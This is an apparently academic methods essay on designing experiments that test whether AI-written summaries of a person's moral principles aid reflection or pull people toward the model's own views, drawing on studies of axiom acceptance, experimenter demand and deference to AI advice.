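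People can change a verdict because the feedback helped them reflect or because they adopted the model's views, so researchers need more information to tell which happened. Before showing participants any principles, they can ask how confident participants are in each verdict. Someone who is reflecting should mostly give up verdicts they held weakly, while someone who gives up firm and weak verdicts equally often is probably deferring. Researchers can also compare the new verdict with the extracting model's own rating. If the model would rate the manager's lie 70, Ana's drop to 25 moved her away from the model's rating, though the principle behind the drop could still reflect the model's leaning toward autonomy.

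A person who changes a principle the model wrote has trusted their own judgment over it, which is evidence that they haven't adopted the model's view on that point. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an edited principle usually keeps the model's terms, and without those terms Ana might never have thought that decisions were relevant.

Exceptions can come from careful thought, but with enough exceptions anyone can make a principle fit any set of verdicts. If Ana adds an exception that covers only the manager's lie, researchers learn nothing new about her. Participants should therefore word their exceptions generally, so that researchers can test them on held-out cases.

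People may leave a conflict unresolved because they are tired, don't understand it, or think the principle and the judgment both deserve some weight. The last is a reasonable result of reflection, so researchers shouldn't score every unresolved conflict as a failure.

### Do people accept an axiom once someone explains it?

Economists have studied a similar conflict for decades. Their standard theory of choice under risk rests on axioms, rules that a rational person's choices supposedly obey. People often break these rules, and economists wanted to know whether they do so by mistake or because they disagree with them.

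In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them violate axioms of rational choice, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their choices. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), this work suggested that people found some axioms compelling and wanted to correct their violations. But an expert who talks someone through their errors puts a lot of pressure on them to agree.

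Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave people written arguments for and against the choices they had made. They were testing the sure-thing principle, which holds that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. Few people changed their choices to follow it. The study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. Humphrey and Kruse later repeated it with real payments and many more people. According to the 2024 version of the paper by Herweg and colleagues, people in the repeated study systematically violated the principle after reading the arguments, though they hadn't before. Explaining a rule can apparently make people less willing to follow it if they also hear the case against it.

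### Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they accepted before confronting them with any violations. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six axioms about choosing between lotteries:

- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from A, B and C, you also choose A when only A and B are available.
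- Transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C.
- Dominance: if one lottery offers a better chance of exceeding any given prize, you choose it.
- Independence: if you choose A over B, you also choose a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing it with a different common part doesn't change your choice.
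- Consistency: if you face the same choice again, you choose the same way.

Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes from $0 to $30. They decided whether to have the rule applied for them or to choose for themselves. Accepting a bad rule could cost them money, because the experimenters paid each person for one decision drawn at random.

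The axioms were mixed with six meaningless rules and six control axioms, each the opposite of a real one. The control for transitivity, for instance, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers C to A. Anyone who accepted rules just to please the experimenters, or to avoid making decisions, would accept these too.

On average, about 85% of participants accepted each real axiom and about 10% accepted each control. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix shows that 60% accepted all six axioms and 64.5% accepted none of the controls.

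Participants then answered 33 lottery questions, many adapted from earlier experiments that had produced violations. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.131$). People can evidently accept a principle without applying it, and the same could well be true of moral principles.

In the last stage, participants saw each violation next to the axiom they had accepted. They could change their lottery choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing. Across 468 violations of real axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47%, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Across 124 violations of control axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 20% and dropped the axiom in 35%.

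The results differed greatly between axioms. In this table, the last two columns give percentages of violations:

| Axiom | Accepted the axiom | Accepted its opposite | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Changed choices to fit the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 78% | 14% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 66% | 0% |
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 29% | 44% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 34% | 24% |
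| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 55% | 25% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 79% | 43% |

People accepted dominance more often than any other axiom but were least likely to change their choices to fit it. Some of the figures for opposites are based on very few violations, only 16 for dominance and 7 for consistency.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested the independence axiom online with 500 people. This time 75% accepted the axiom and 25% accepted its opposite. When participants saw their violations, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of cases and to fit its opposite in 31%. So when a rule is hard to follow and people aren't paying much attention, revising their choices to match it is almost no evidence that the rule expresses their values.

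The online study also suggests that people who side with the axiom have not necessarily thought harder. Participants with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36% of cases and dropped it in 17%. Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). People who changed their choices also made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. The faster group may simply have had stronger preferences, but the same pattern in a feedback loop would be some evidence of deference.

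### Reconsidering without seeing the axiom

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, presenting essentially the same choice in different ways. When a student's answers differed, the screen showed both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both cases or differently. The student, who was never shown an axiom, could then change either answer, both or neither.

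Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and went through the procedure again. Their answers were inconsistent in 22.4% of the possible instances at the start and 8.4% at the end. Cyclic choices, which violate transitivity, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Violations declined for every axiom except the one requiring that a choice not depend on whether people know what else could have happened earlier. If the students had merely wanted to look consistent, they would probably have removed those violations as well.

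About half of the pairs the students reviewed were placebos, in which the two answers already agreed. Students who attended both sessions changed 46.0% of inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of placebos. This rules out a general habit of changing answers whenever given the chance, but not pressure to look consistent, because someone whose answers already agree has no reason to change them. Benjamin and colleagues call experimenter demand the central limitation of all methods that help people see how they violate axioms.

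### The challenge to the control axioms

Herweg and colleagues argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. The real axioms may have looked unusually sensible next to absurd opposites and meaningless rules, and the screen showed no reasons for rejecting them. Also, only people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it could revise, which excluded those who had disagreed with it from the start.

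Their own experiment, at the University of Bonn, used four axioms and no controls. They called the axioms "choice assistants" rather than rules. They displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they might regret, such as winning nothing when the other lottery would have paid €30. At the end, every participant reviewed each axiom together with all the choices relevant to it, including those that already satisfied it.

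Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person finally accepted the axiom and changed their choices to fit it. They classified it as intentional if the person finally rejected the axiom and went on violating it. Of the violations that fell clearly into one group or the other, about 70% were intentional. The main results, from 237 people, were:

| Axiom | Accepted at first | Violated at least once | Intentional share of clear violations | Same share among people who accepted the axiom at first |
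|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% | 63% |

The consistency axiom here was a little different, since it required people to treat two lotteries with the same odds and prizes alike.

The last column shows that the share of violations classed as intentional falls by about 30 percentage points for each axiom if researchers leave out everyone who didn't accept the axiom at first, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. But the classification used by Herweg and colleagues favours the conclusion that violations are intentional. It counts a violation as a mistake only if the person changes a choice, so someone who rejects an axiom, breaks it and then changes nothing counts as violating it intentionally. In about 71% of the violations classed as intentional, the person's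 opinion of the axiom was the same at the end as at the start. Many of these people surely meant what they said, but some may have clicked through without reconsidering.

It is also unclear whether the control axioms inflated acceptance. Acceptance rates in Bonn were lower for all four axioms, but the diagrams, explanations and participants differed as well. Settling the question would require randomly assigning people to see the axioms with or without their opposites. Researchers who use reversed moral principles as controls could easily run the same test.

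Bayle and colleagues instead kept the controls. They first reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, allowing for each person having contributed several answers. For all six axioms, people still accepted the real version far more often than the control. Overall, people were also still more likely to revise their choices to fit real axioms than controls, but among the individual axioms, the difference was statistically significant only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

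Bayle and colleagues suggest that people recognise violations of simple axioms as mistakes but don't notice violations of complicated ones. They also interpret the results for independence as people rejecting that axiom. The data don't establish this, since someone who doesn't understand a conflict and someone who rejects the rule may both leave their choices unchanged. For consistency, there were too few violations of the control to conclude anything.

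They then ran a new, preregistered experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans recruited online. Participants accepted the axiom 78% of the time and its opposite 51% of the time. Those who had broken the axiom revised an average of 21% of their violations to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite. The effect persisted but was much smaller than in the original laboratory study ($d$ fell from about 1.30 to 0.50). Half the participants accepted a rule that hardly anyone would defend, which is another reason not to trust a high acceptance rate without a control.

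The evidence on transitivity is mixed. It is one of the two axioms for which Nielsen and Rehbeck's main result holds up best, but Herweg and colleagues classified 73% of its clear violations as intentional. Their display of the lotteries doesn't seem to explain this, because the figure was 83% among another 112 people who saw Nielsen and Rehbeck's format. Whether people seem to correct a mistake or stand by their choices evidently depends a great deal on the procedure and on how researchers classify the answers.

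### What carries over to moral principles

The feedback loop should show participants all the verdicts that a principle contradicts on one screen. If a principle contradicts 5 of Ana's 20 verdicts and she sees them one at a time, each looks like her own mistake, but together they suggest that the principle is wrong.

The screen should also show some verdicts that agree with the principle, as Benjamin and colleagues did with their placebos. The number of conflicts needs a limit, because people stop trying to resolve them. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

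Researchers should follow participants who reject a principle as well as those who accept it, especially when comparing arms. If people endorse 78% of their own principles and 70% of yoked ones, an analysis of endorsed principles alone compares groups formed partly by the participants' own choices, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The main analysis should count every contradiction between a principle and a verdict, whether or not the person endorsed the principle.

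Other features of the economic experiments don't apply here. Economists fix the axioms in advance and show everyone the same ones, so a violation reveals something about the participant. A model that extracts principles writes a different one for each person after reading that person's verdicts. When that principle contradicts a verdict, the model may have described the person badly. Ana, for instance, would have had no conflict over the manager if the model had written the principle about health.

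This weakens the main inference in this research. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat revised choices as better evidence of what people want, because people make them with more information. But in the feedback loop, a model with its own leanings selects that information. A person who changes a verdict to fit the principle may be correcting a mistake or giving up a sound judgment because the model summarised it poorly.

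Researchers can test how much the choice of principle matters. For each participant, the model writes two principles that fit the participant's other verdicts about equally well but imply different verdicts on one target case. Researchers then show the participant one of the two at random. Suppose people who read the principle condemning the manager's lie finish with an average rating of 42, and those who read the principle permitting it finish with 58. Because the principles were assigned at random, the choice of principle caused the 16-point gap. If the gap is close to zero, people are probably relying on their own view of the case.

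The lottery experiments also differed in that participants could lose money by accepting a bad rule, whereas no one can pay people for correct moral verdicts. A partial substitute is to ask participants whether they would let a principle determine their ratings of the next ten cases, which they haven't read. This makes them consider the principle as a general commitment and not just as a sentence that sounds good.

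Most people expect moral principles to have exceptions, which axioms don't allow. A screen for moral conflicts therefore needs to let people keep a principle and treat their judgment as an exception to it, an option the lottery experiments didn't offer.

### Pressure to look consistent

Showing someone's principle next to a verdict that contradicts it implies that something needs fixing. This can make people want to please the researchers and to look consistent. Asking them to endorse principles beforehand can weaken the wish to please, because they then face their own commitment rather than the experimenter's advice. But it may strengthen the wish to look consistent, because they have put that commitment on record.

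Wording helps to some extent. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants that the rule would have led to a different choice from theirs and explained why their choices violated it. Herweg and colleagues did not tell participants that their choices were inconsistent. Researchers can also measure what confrontation adds by having all participants read the same principles and rate the cases again, but pointing out the conflicts to only a random half.

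No wording is perfectly neutral, so it is useful to know how much the remaining pressure could change people's answers. The economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed in 2018 that researchers deliberately signal an expectation in each direction and measure how far the answers move. In the feedback loop, a random half of each arm could read, "We expect people to bring their ratings into line with the principles." The other half would read, "We expect people to stand by their first ratings."

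Let $r^+$ be the share of conflicts in which people change the verdict after the signal favouring change, and $r^-$ the share after the signal favouring their first ratings. The share without any pressure should lie between the two. This assumes that the signals are at least as strong as the pressure people would otherwise feel, and that people don't react by doing the opposite. The difference between people who see their own principles and people who see yoked ones then lies between

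$$r^-_{\text{own}} - r^+_{\text{yoked}} \quad \text{and} \quad r^+_{\text{own}} - r^-_{\text{yoked}}.$$

Suppose the signals give 52% and 40% for people's own principles, and 33% and 24% for yoked ones. The difference is then at least 7 points ($40 - 33$) and at most 28 ($52 - 24$). Even if demand worked entirely in favour of people's own principles, it couldn't explain the whole effect.

These limits have sampling error too. If individual shares have a standard deviation of 30 points and each of the four groups has 200 people, the 95% interval around the lower limit runs from about 1 to 13. With 50 people per group, it runs from about −5 to 19, so the experiment couldn't rule out demand as the whole explanation.

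The signals vary only what participants think the researchers want, so they may hardly affect someone who changes a verdict to avoid feeling inconsistent. New cases can provide some evidence of this motive, because someone who just wants to remove a visible conflict has no reason to change how they judge a similar lie that never appeared on the screen. If Ana lowers her rating of the manager but still thinks it fine for a landlord to hide a planned sale from his tenants until after the holidays, she has probably changed one answer to remove the conflict without changing her mind about decisions.

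## Hiding the source and varying the reasons

Ana accepted the principle about people's decisions when a screen presented it as an account of her own ratings. She may have found it convincing. She may also have trusted an AI to be right about lying, or assumed that she already held any view someone found in her answers. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can keep the principle the same and vary what they tell participants about its source and the reasons they give for it.

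### Crossing the real source with the stated one

A principle has an actual source and a source label, which is what researchers tell participants about its origin. In a crossed design, researchers pair every actual source with every label and randomly assign participants to the combinations. The invented percentages below show how many principles people might endorse in such a design. The principles include yoked principles (induced from someone else's ratings) and prior-only principles (written by the model alone).

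| Actual source | "Your own answers" | "Another participant's answers" | "An AI's own view" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 78 | 73 | 72 | 76 |
| Another participant's ratings | 70 | 62 | 61 | 67 |
| The model alone | 66 | 58 | 57 | 63 |

Figures in the same column differ only because of what the principles contain. With the label "an AI's own view", for example, people endorse their own principles 11 points more often than a stranger's. Figures in the same row differ only because of the label. A stranger's principles gain 9 points when researchers attribute them to the participant and not to an AI, while the participant's own gain 6. The difference between those gains is the interaction:

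$$(78 - 72) - (70 - 61) = -3.$$

A negative interaction would mean the label makes people slightly worse at telling their own principles from a stranger's. But with 200 people per cell and a standard deviation of 25 points, its standard error is about 3.5 points, so this experiment couldn't distinguish the interaction from zero. Researchers can analyse coherence and model pull (how far people move toward the model's ratings) in the same way.

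People who get no label often still guess at the source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed Americans AI-written messages about public policies in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026). Of those who got no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. In a feedback loop, most participants who get no label would probably assume that the principles came from the ratings they had just given, so the "no label" column measures the effect of that assumption.

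Labels can change how people rate a text. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak separated the actual source of a message from its presumed source. AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones, but an AI label reduced the effect. The natural label for the feedback loop is mixed, such as "an AI wrote this from your answers", and people may react mostly to "an AI wrote this". In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as less reliable when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human" ($d = 0.28$), and "human + AI" did no better than "AI".

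The label "your own answers" may matter more than any contrast between humans and AI. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people write arguments about reasoning problems and then evaluate arguments supposedly written by others, one of which was secretly their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected their own argument. People apparently examine a claim less critically when they think it is theirs. However, Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* reports that about half the participants said they had noticed the switch. The main analysis excluded these participants, who tended to have done well on the logic problems, so the result may mostly describe people who weren't paying much attention.

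Researchers can make some of these comparisons without deceiving anyone. When the principles come from Ana's ratings, "An AI wrote this" and "This describes your answers" are both true, and researchers can randomly choose which fact to emphasise. They need a false label only to test whether she would accept a stranger's principle as her own.

### Deferring and being convinced

If the source label matters, people are probably deferring at least a little, which means believing something because of who said it. If a physicist says there are more than four phases of matter, most people believe it without checking, and that is sensible. Someone who is convinced by reasons has weighed them with their own judgment, and can accept a good argument even from a person they distrust.

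*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reviews why philosophers worry about deference in ethics. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest said so. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that such deference limits people's moral growth, because they get a verdict without understanding why it is right. Others object that it is inauthentic, or that people who defer contribute less to their moral community. Some writers on artificial moral advisers disagree, because they care mainly about whether people make better decisions, which a reliable adviser would help them do. Deference can also be partial, as when a person gives weight to both a friend's argument and the friend's good judgment.

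The feedback loop adds a complication because the feedback describes Ana's own views rather than what is right. If she defers to it, she is treating the model as an authority on her own mind, and even someone who would never take moral instruction from a chatbot might do that. She could also import the model's views by being convinced, since an argument that reflects the model's leaning toward autonomy can convince her completely.

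### Three experiments on moral advice from AI

Landes and colleagues tried to find out which of the two happens when people take moral advice from a language model. In their first study, 189 people in the UK judged six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice for either the selfish option or the generous one. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from Frederick Shields, who had a doctorate in philosophy.

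On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous), people who read selfish advice answered about 13 points lower than people who read generous advice. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from a philosopher or an AI changed this gap by only 2 points. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous. The study was too small to show that the two labels were equally persuasive, since the 95% interval for the 2-point change runs from about 13 points in one direction to 9 in the other.

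The second study, with 490 people, varied the AI's track record. Participants judged a dilemma, asked an experimental "AdviceAI" some of their own questions, and then judged the dilemma again after seeing its advice. For some participants, the researchers had instructed the model to be useless. One who asked about lazy teammates was advised to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the useless version −33 and the useful one 38 on a scale from −50 to 50.

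Everyone then read sensible advice, written in advance, about the original dilemma. Selfish and generous advice moved people about 24 points apart if they had first encountered the useful AI, and about 29 points apart if they had first encountered the useless one. The difference isn't significant ($p = 0.298$), and it is the opposite of what we would expect if people deferred to advisers who had proved themselves.

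People might still defer to advice that looks reasonable, whoever it comes from. The third study therefore varied the reasons. All 663 participants had used the good version of AdviceAI and got a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group read it with the reasons from the earlier studies. Another read it without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length equal. The last group read it with absurd reasons, for instance that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

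The bare recommendation made answers 6.9 points more selfish. Good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons pushed people 6.9 points the other way, although Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if they see no obvious fault, follow it because the model recommended it.

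That claim is slightly stronger than the data support. If the groups were about equal in size, the published averages imply that people who read good reasons moved almost 10 points, roughly 3 more than those who read none. The 95% interval around that difference runs from about −1 to 7, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the recommendation.

The materials also limited how much the reasons could matter. The neutral restatement mentioned the $300 offer, which is the main reason to sell the laptop online. The "good" reasons may not have impressed many people, since participants in the first study had rated the selfish advice only 39 out of 100, against 79 for the generous advice. Also, no group judged the dilemma twice without a recommendation, so some of the 6.9 points could be ordinary drift.

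*Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026) reports a similar result with a different kind of dilemma. In this experiment, 1,269 people judged a dilemma about sacrificing someone, with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. Adding an argument did not make people more likely to accept the advice, whichever adviser they thought they had. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people may take advice, well argued or not, because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. The advice with an argument differed in length from the advice without one, a difference Landes and colleagues had controlled for. Still, it is more credible that reasons add little when a large experiment on killing and a smaller one on laptops give similar results.

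Venerina and colleagues, by contrast, found that justifications made an AI's answers much more influential, but the answers in their study contradicted common moral opinion. Participants probably don't find such an answer good enough on its own, and a justification may be what leads them to accept it. If so, reasons matter most for principles that a participant would otherwise find strange.

### What people say about AI and what they do

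People are wary of moral advice from machines when asked about it directly. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) compared ratings of human and AI advisers in four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first study, people trusted the AI less than a human who gave identical advice, were less willing to rely on it in future, and said they would blame others more for following it. Even those who agreed with the AI's advice were less confident that they would agree with it next time than people who had agreed with a human.

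These are attitudes toward the adviser. Participants in that first study gave their verdict before they saw the advice and did not give another, so the results can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, people who trusted the AI less still followed it about as much, though they may not have realised it. In an earlier study by Krügel and colleagues, summarised in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of participants said that the statements they read had not influenced them, although their answers had moved toward those statements. Participants' distrust of the model, or their denial that they followed it, is therefore very weak evidence about whether they adopted its views.

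Outside ethics, the evidence that an AI label hardly affects persuasion is stronger. Gallegos and colleagues collected data from 1,601 participants in 2024 and found that messages about policies raised support for them by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose 1.04 points less among people told that an AI wrote the message than among people told that a human expert did, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. This comparison includes people who didn't believe the label. The study used policies on which few people had firm opinions, so the label could matter more for moral views that people care about.

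If a feedback loop produces a model pull of 0.20 whether the principles are labelled "AI", "another participant" or not at all, the model may still be influencing people. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, an AI wrote every message, and the messages changed people's opinions under every label. Hiding the source removes the influence of the participant's attitude to the supposed author, but the content can still influence them, because a principle that favours autonomy does so with or without a label. To measure the influence of content, researchers have to vary the principles themselves or assign people to models that disagree.

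### Adding reasons to the feedback loop

Researchers can test the role of reasons by showing the same induced principle in three versions. Ana's might be:

- The principle alone: "A lie is permissible if it spares someone pain and does not take away a decision they would want to make."
- The principle with her own cases: the same sentence, and then "You rated the lie to the dying grandmother 85 and the doctor's lie about the scan 15."
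- The principle with the model's argument: the same sentence, and then "People can run their own lives only if others don't hide the facts they need, so even a kind lie can wrong the person it protects."

All three should be about equally long, which means adding a neutral restatement to the first.

The difference between the first two versions estimates what people gain from seeing the evidence in their own ratings. If people who see their own cases become more coherent but move no further toward the model's ratings, that supports the view that feedback aids reflection. The difference between the first and third versions estimates the effect of the model's argument. If the argument mainly increases model pull, including on held-out cases, the model is persuading people as well as describing them.

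A fixed rule should select the supporting cases, for example the three that the principle covers most clearly. If the model chose them, it could leave out every rating that doesn't fit, such as Ana's 60 for the manager. Showing people only those of their own ratings that fit is also a way of arguing for the principle, and it may be very persuasive.

These versions differ slightly from the comparison that Landes and colleagues made, because a moral principle is itself a reason for a verdict, whereas "Sell the laptop online" contains no reason. If all three versions have the same effect, people could be deferring, or the principle could be convincing on its own. A fourth version would distinguish these explanations by giving only a verdict: "The pattern in your answers suggests that the manager's lie was wrong." If that changes Ana's rating as much as the principle does, she probably isn't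 reasoning from the principle.

Researchers could also give each principle either a strong or a weak argument, as rated by independent judges. People who weigh the reasons should respond more to the strong one. The weak argument should be poor but not absurd, because rejecting an absurd argument shows only that participants read it. Researchers could also record how long people spend reading. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a source's status affects how much effort people put into understanding its reasons, but not how they evaluate those reasons once they have made that effort. In a test with equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect people's evaluations. A label might therefore change reading times without changing verdicts.

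### Checking that the source stayed hidden

After the last ratings, researchers should ask participants where they think the principles came from, with "I don't know" as an option. Asking earlier would make people suspicious. In labeled arms, the answers show how many people believed the label. Gallegos and colleagues found that 94.6% believed the AI label and 89.3% the human one. A label that people doubt can lose its effect. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that readers in an experiment found messages labeled as human less empathetic the more they suspected that an AI had edited them.

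When the principles carry no label, researchers should compare guesses between arms. If 62% of people who saw their own principles guess that these came from their answers, and 55% of people who saw a stranger's principles guess the same, participants could hardly tell the difference. A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that the blinding failed. Ana may guess correctly because the principles fit her so well, which is what the model is supposed to achieve. Researchers should therefore also ask participants why they guessed as they did, because "it matched what I said" suggests that the principles fit, while "it sounded like ChatGPT" suggests that the participant recognized the writing style.

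People who guess right or disbelieve the label should stay in the main analysis, as should participants who suspect a deception. In a planned secondary analysis, Gallegos and colleagues excluded disbelievers, which removed 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group. The estimated disadvantage of the AI label grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points ($p = 0.063$). Researchers can report a result like this as a check on the main one.

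Readers are most likely to identify a principle's source from its style. If some principles come from a model and others from people, for instance because participants have edited them, readers may recognise the model's phrasing. A neutral writer who doesn't know where any principle came from could rewrite them all in the same plain style. Using another language model for this would be a mistake, because it could make Ana's principle firmer than she would. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers more opinionated, competent and positive when they had used it.

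Human writers can distort principles too. To check a paraphrase for distortion, researchers can ask raters to predict verdicts on a few cases from the original and from the paraphrase. If the original implies that the manager's lie was wrong and the paraphrase leaves that question open, the paraphrase needs more work. Rewriting also can't hide which values the principles favour. Five principles about autonomy will still be about autonomy after rewriting, and a participant who knows how chatbots talk about ethics may recognise them.

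Participants' written comments can reveal which arm they were in to the blinded raters who score the results, so someone else should first remove phrases such as "I disagree with the AI here". Analysts can work with arms named A, B and C until they have decided on exclusions and written the analysis code. Otherwise, even without meaning to, they could choose whichever reasonable analysis makes the feedback look best.

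### Asking again after disclosure

After taking all other measurements, researchers can tell participants the truth and ask whether they still endorse each principle. Ana would learn that a model wrote hers from her ratings, that it would rate the manager's lie 20, and that it wrote a similar principle about autonomy for most other participants. This gives her a reason to reconsider if she accepted the principle only because she took it for her own view, and if she still endorses it, she at least knows where it came from.

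Some people withdraw an endorsement just because they are asked again, so this test needs its own controls. Researchers can randomly give participants the full disclosure, no disclosure, or a true but irrelevant one, such as the model's leanings on a topic that the principles don't touch. Suppose endorsement starts at 78% in each group, then falls to 66% after the full disclosure, 75% after none and 71% after the irrelevant one. Of the 12-point drop after full disclosure, asking again accounts for 3 points and general distrust of a biased model for another 4. The remaining 5 are a response to the model's leaning on the topic that the principles do address.

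An endorsement that survives disclosure is still weak evidence that the view was the person's own. By then, the principle may already have changed the opinions Ana uses to judge it. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people in two experiments wrote about social issues with an AI that offered slanted autocomplete suggestions, and their attitudes moved toward the views those suggestions favored. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people of the bias before and after the task and that "nothing helped". People may also keep a principle because they like how it sounds. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers objected to many of the ways AI had distorted their opinions, but they still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about the distortions.

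A withdrawn endorsement also doesn't prove that the person had imported the model's view. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The model was instructed to be truthful and argued for the consensus among economists. Some participants first read a warning that it was biased against their political party. The strongest warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 28% (from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a five-point scale), and these people argued with the model more. The model's arguments were presumably about as good as they were without the warning, so the warning led some people to resist a correction they would otherwise have accepted. Ana might likewise reject a principle that describes her well because she has learned that it also matches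 the model's views.

Comparing the principles people drop after disclosure with their original held-out ratings can help show why they dropped them. If they mostly drop principles that fitted those ratings poorly, disclosure is helping them identify principles that were never theirs. If they drop well-fitting and poorly fitting principles equally often, they are probably reacting to learning about the model's role.

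## Comparing with reflection that has no model in it

Ana might have lowered her rating of the manager's lie if someone had just asked her to think about it again. Comparing the feedback loop with yoked principles can't show whether she needed a model, because participants in both arms read something a model wrote. To find out what the feedback adds to a person's own thinking, researchers need an arm without a model. They can build one in several ways, and their choice largely determines how useful the loop looks.

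### From judging again to a human reader

Each arm in this table resembles the feedback loop more closely than the arm above it does. All participants rate the 40 cases at the start and again at the end. The figures for gains in coherence are invented.

| What participants do in between | Gain | What it adds to the arm above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | |
| An unrelated task as long as the loop | 2 | Time away from the cases |
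| Reread their own ratings | 5 | Attention to their own judgments |
| See pairs of their ratings that seem to conflict | 6 | Knowing where the conflicts are |
| Write principles and check them against their ratings | 7 | Having to generalise |
| Respond to principles a human reader wrote from their ratings | 8 | Someone else's account of their views |
| The feedback loop | 8 | A model in place of the reader |

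With these figures, a company selling the system could claim that it raises coherence by 6 points more than judging the cases twice. A sceptic could answer that people who write their own principles come within a point of the system's gain. Both would be right, but each claim needs its own comparison.

Having people judge the cases again is the fair control for testing whether the loop does anything beyond repetition and chance. An unrelated task, such as watching a video, also lets people forget some of their first answers and get tired or bored. This control suits a test of whether ten minutes with the system are more useful than ten minutes on something else. Neither control gives people much reason to reconsider their views, so a gain over either could come entirely from extra thought. Rereading is the simplest control that tests for this.

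The arm with conflicting pairs tests whether people need principles or only need to see which of their ratings conflict. Researchers can write pairs of morally equivalent cases in advance, then show each participant the pairs they rated most differently, along with a few they rated alike. A fixed rule selects the pairs, so no model's leanings affect the choice. If these participants gain as much as those in the full loop, the principles were unnecessary.

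A group that writes its own principles provides the hardest test of the claim that a model helps people put into words what they already believe, because its participants have to find the words themselves. They should write five principles, see which of their verdicts each one contradicts, and have the same options for resolving the conflicts as the AI feedback group. Participants or blinded human raters can identify the contradictions, provided the AI feedback group uses the same method. If a model identified them, this group's reflection would no longer be free of models.

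Even the principles people reach by themselves can depend on how cases are presented to them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers read a set of cases substantially influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards. Researchers should therefore randomise the order of the cases in every arm, or they may mistake an order effect for a person's own commitments.

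A human reader should get the same 20 cases and participant ratings as the extracting model, and write five principles in the same format without using AI. This comparison tests whether a model does the job better than a person would. It also helps show whether import is particular to models, since human readers have leanings too. If participants move a fifth of the way toward the summariser's ratings whether the summariser is a model or a person, the danger lies in letting anyone else summarise one's views. The study needs many readers, since with only one it would compare the model with a single person's opinions. At half an hour per participant, readers for 200 people would need 100 hours. Their participants would also have to wait for the principles, so every arm would need the same delay.

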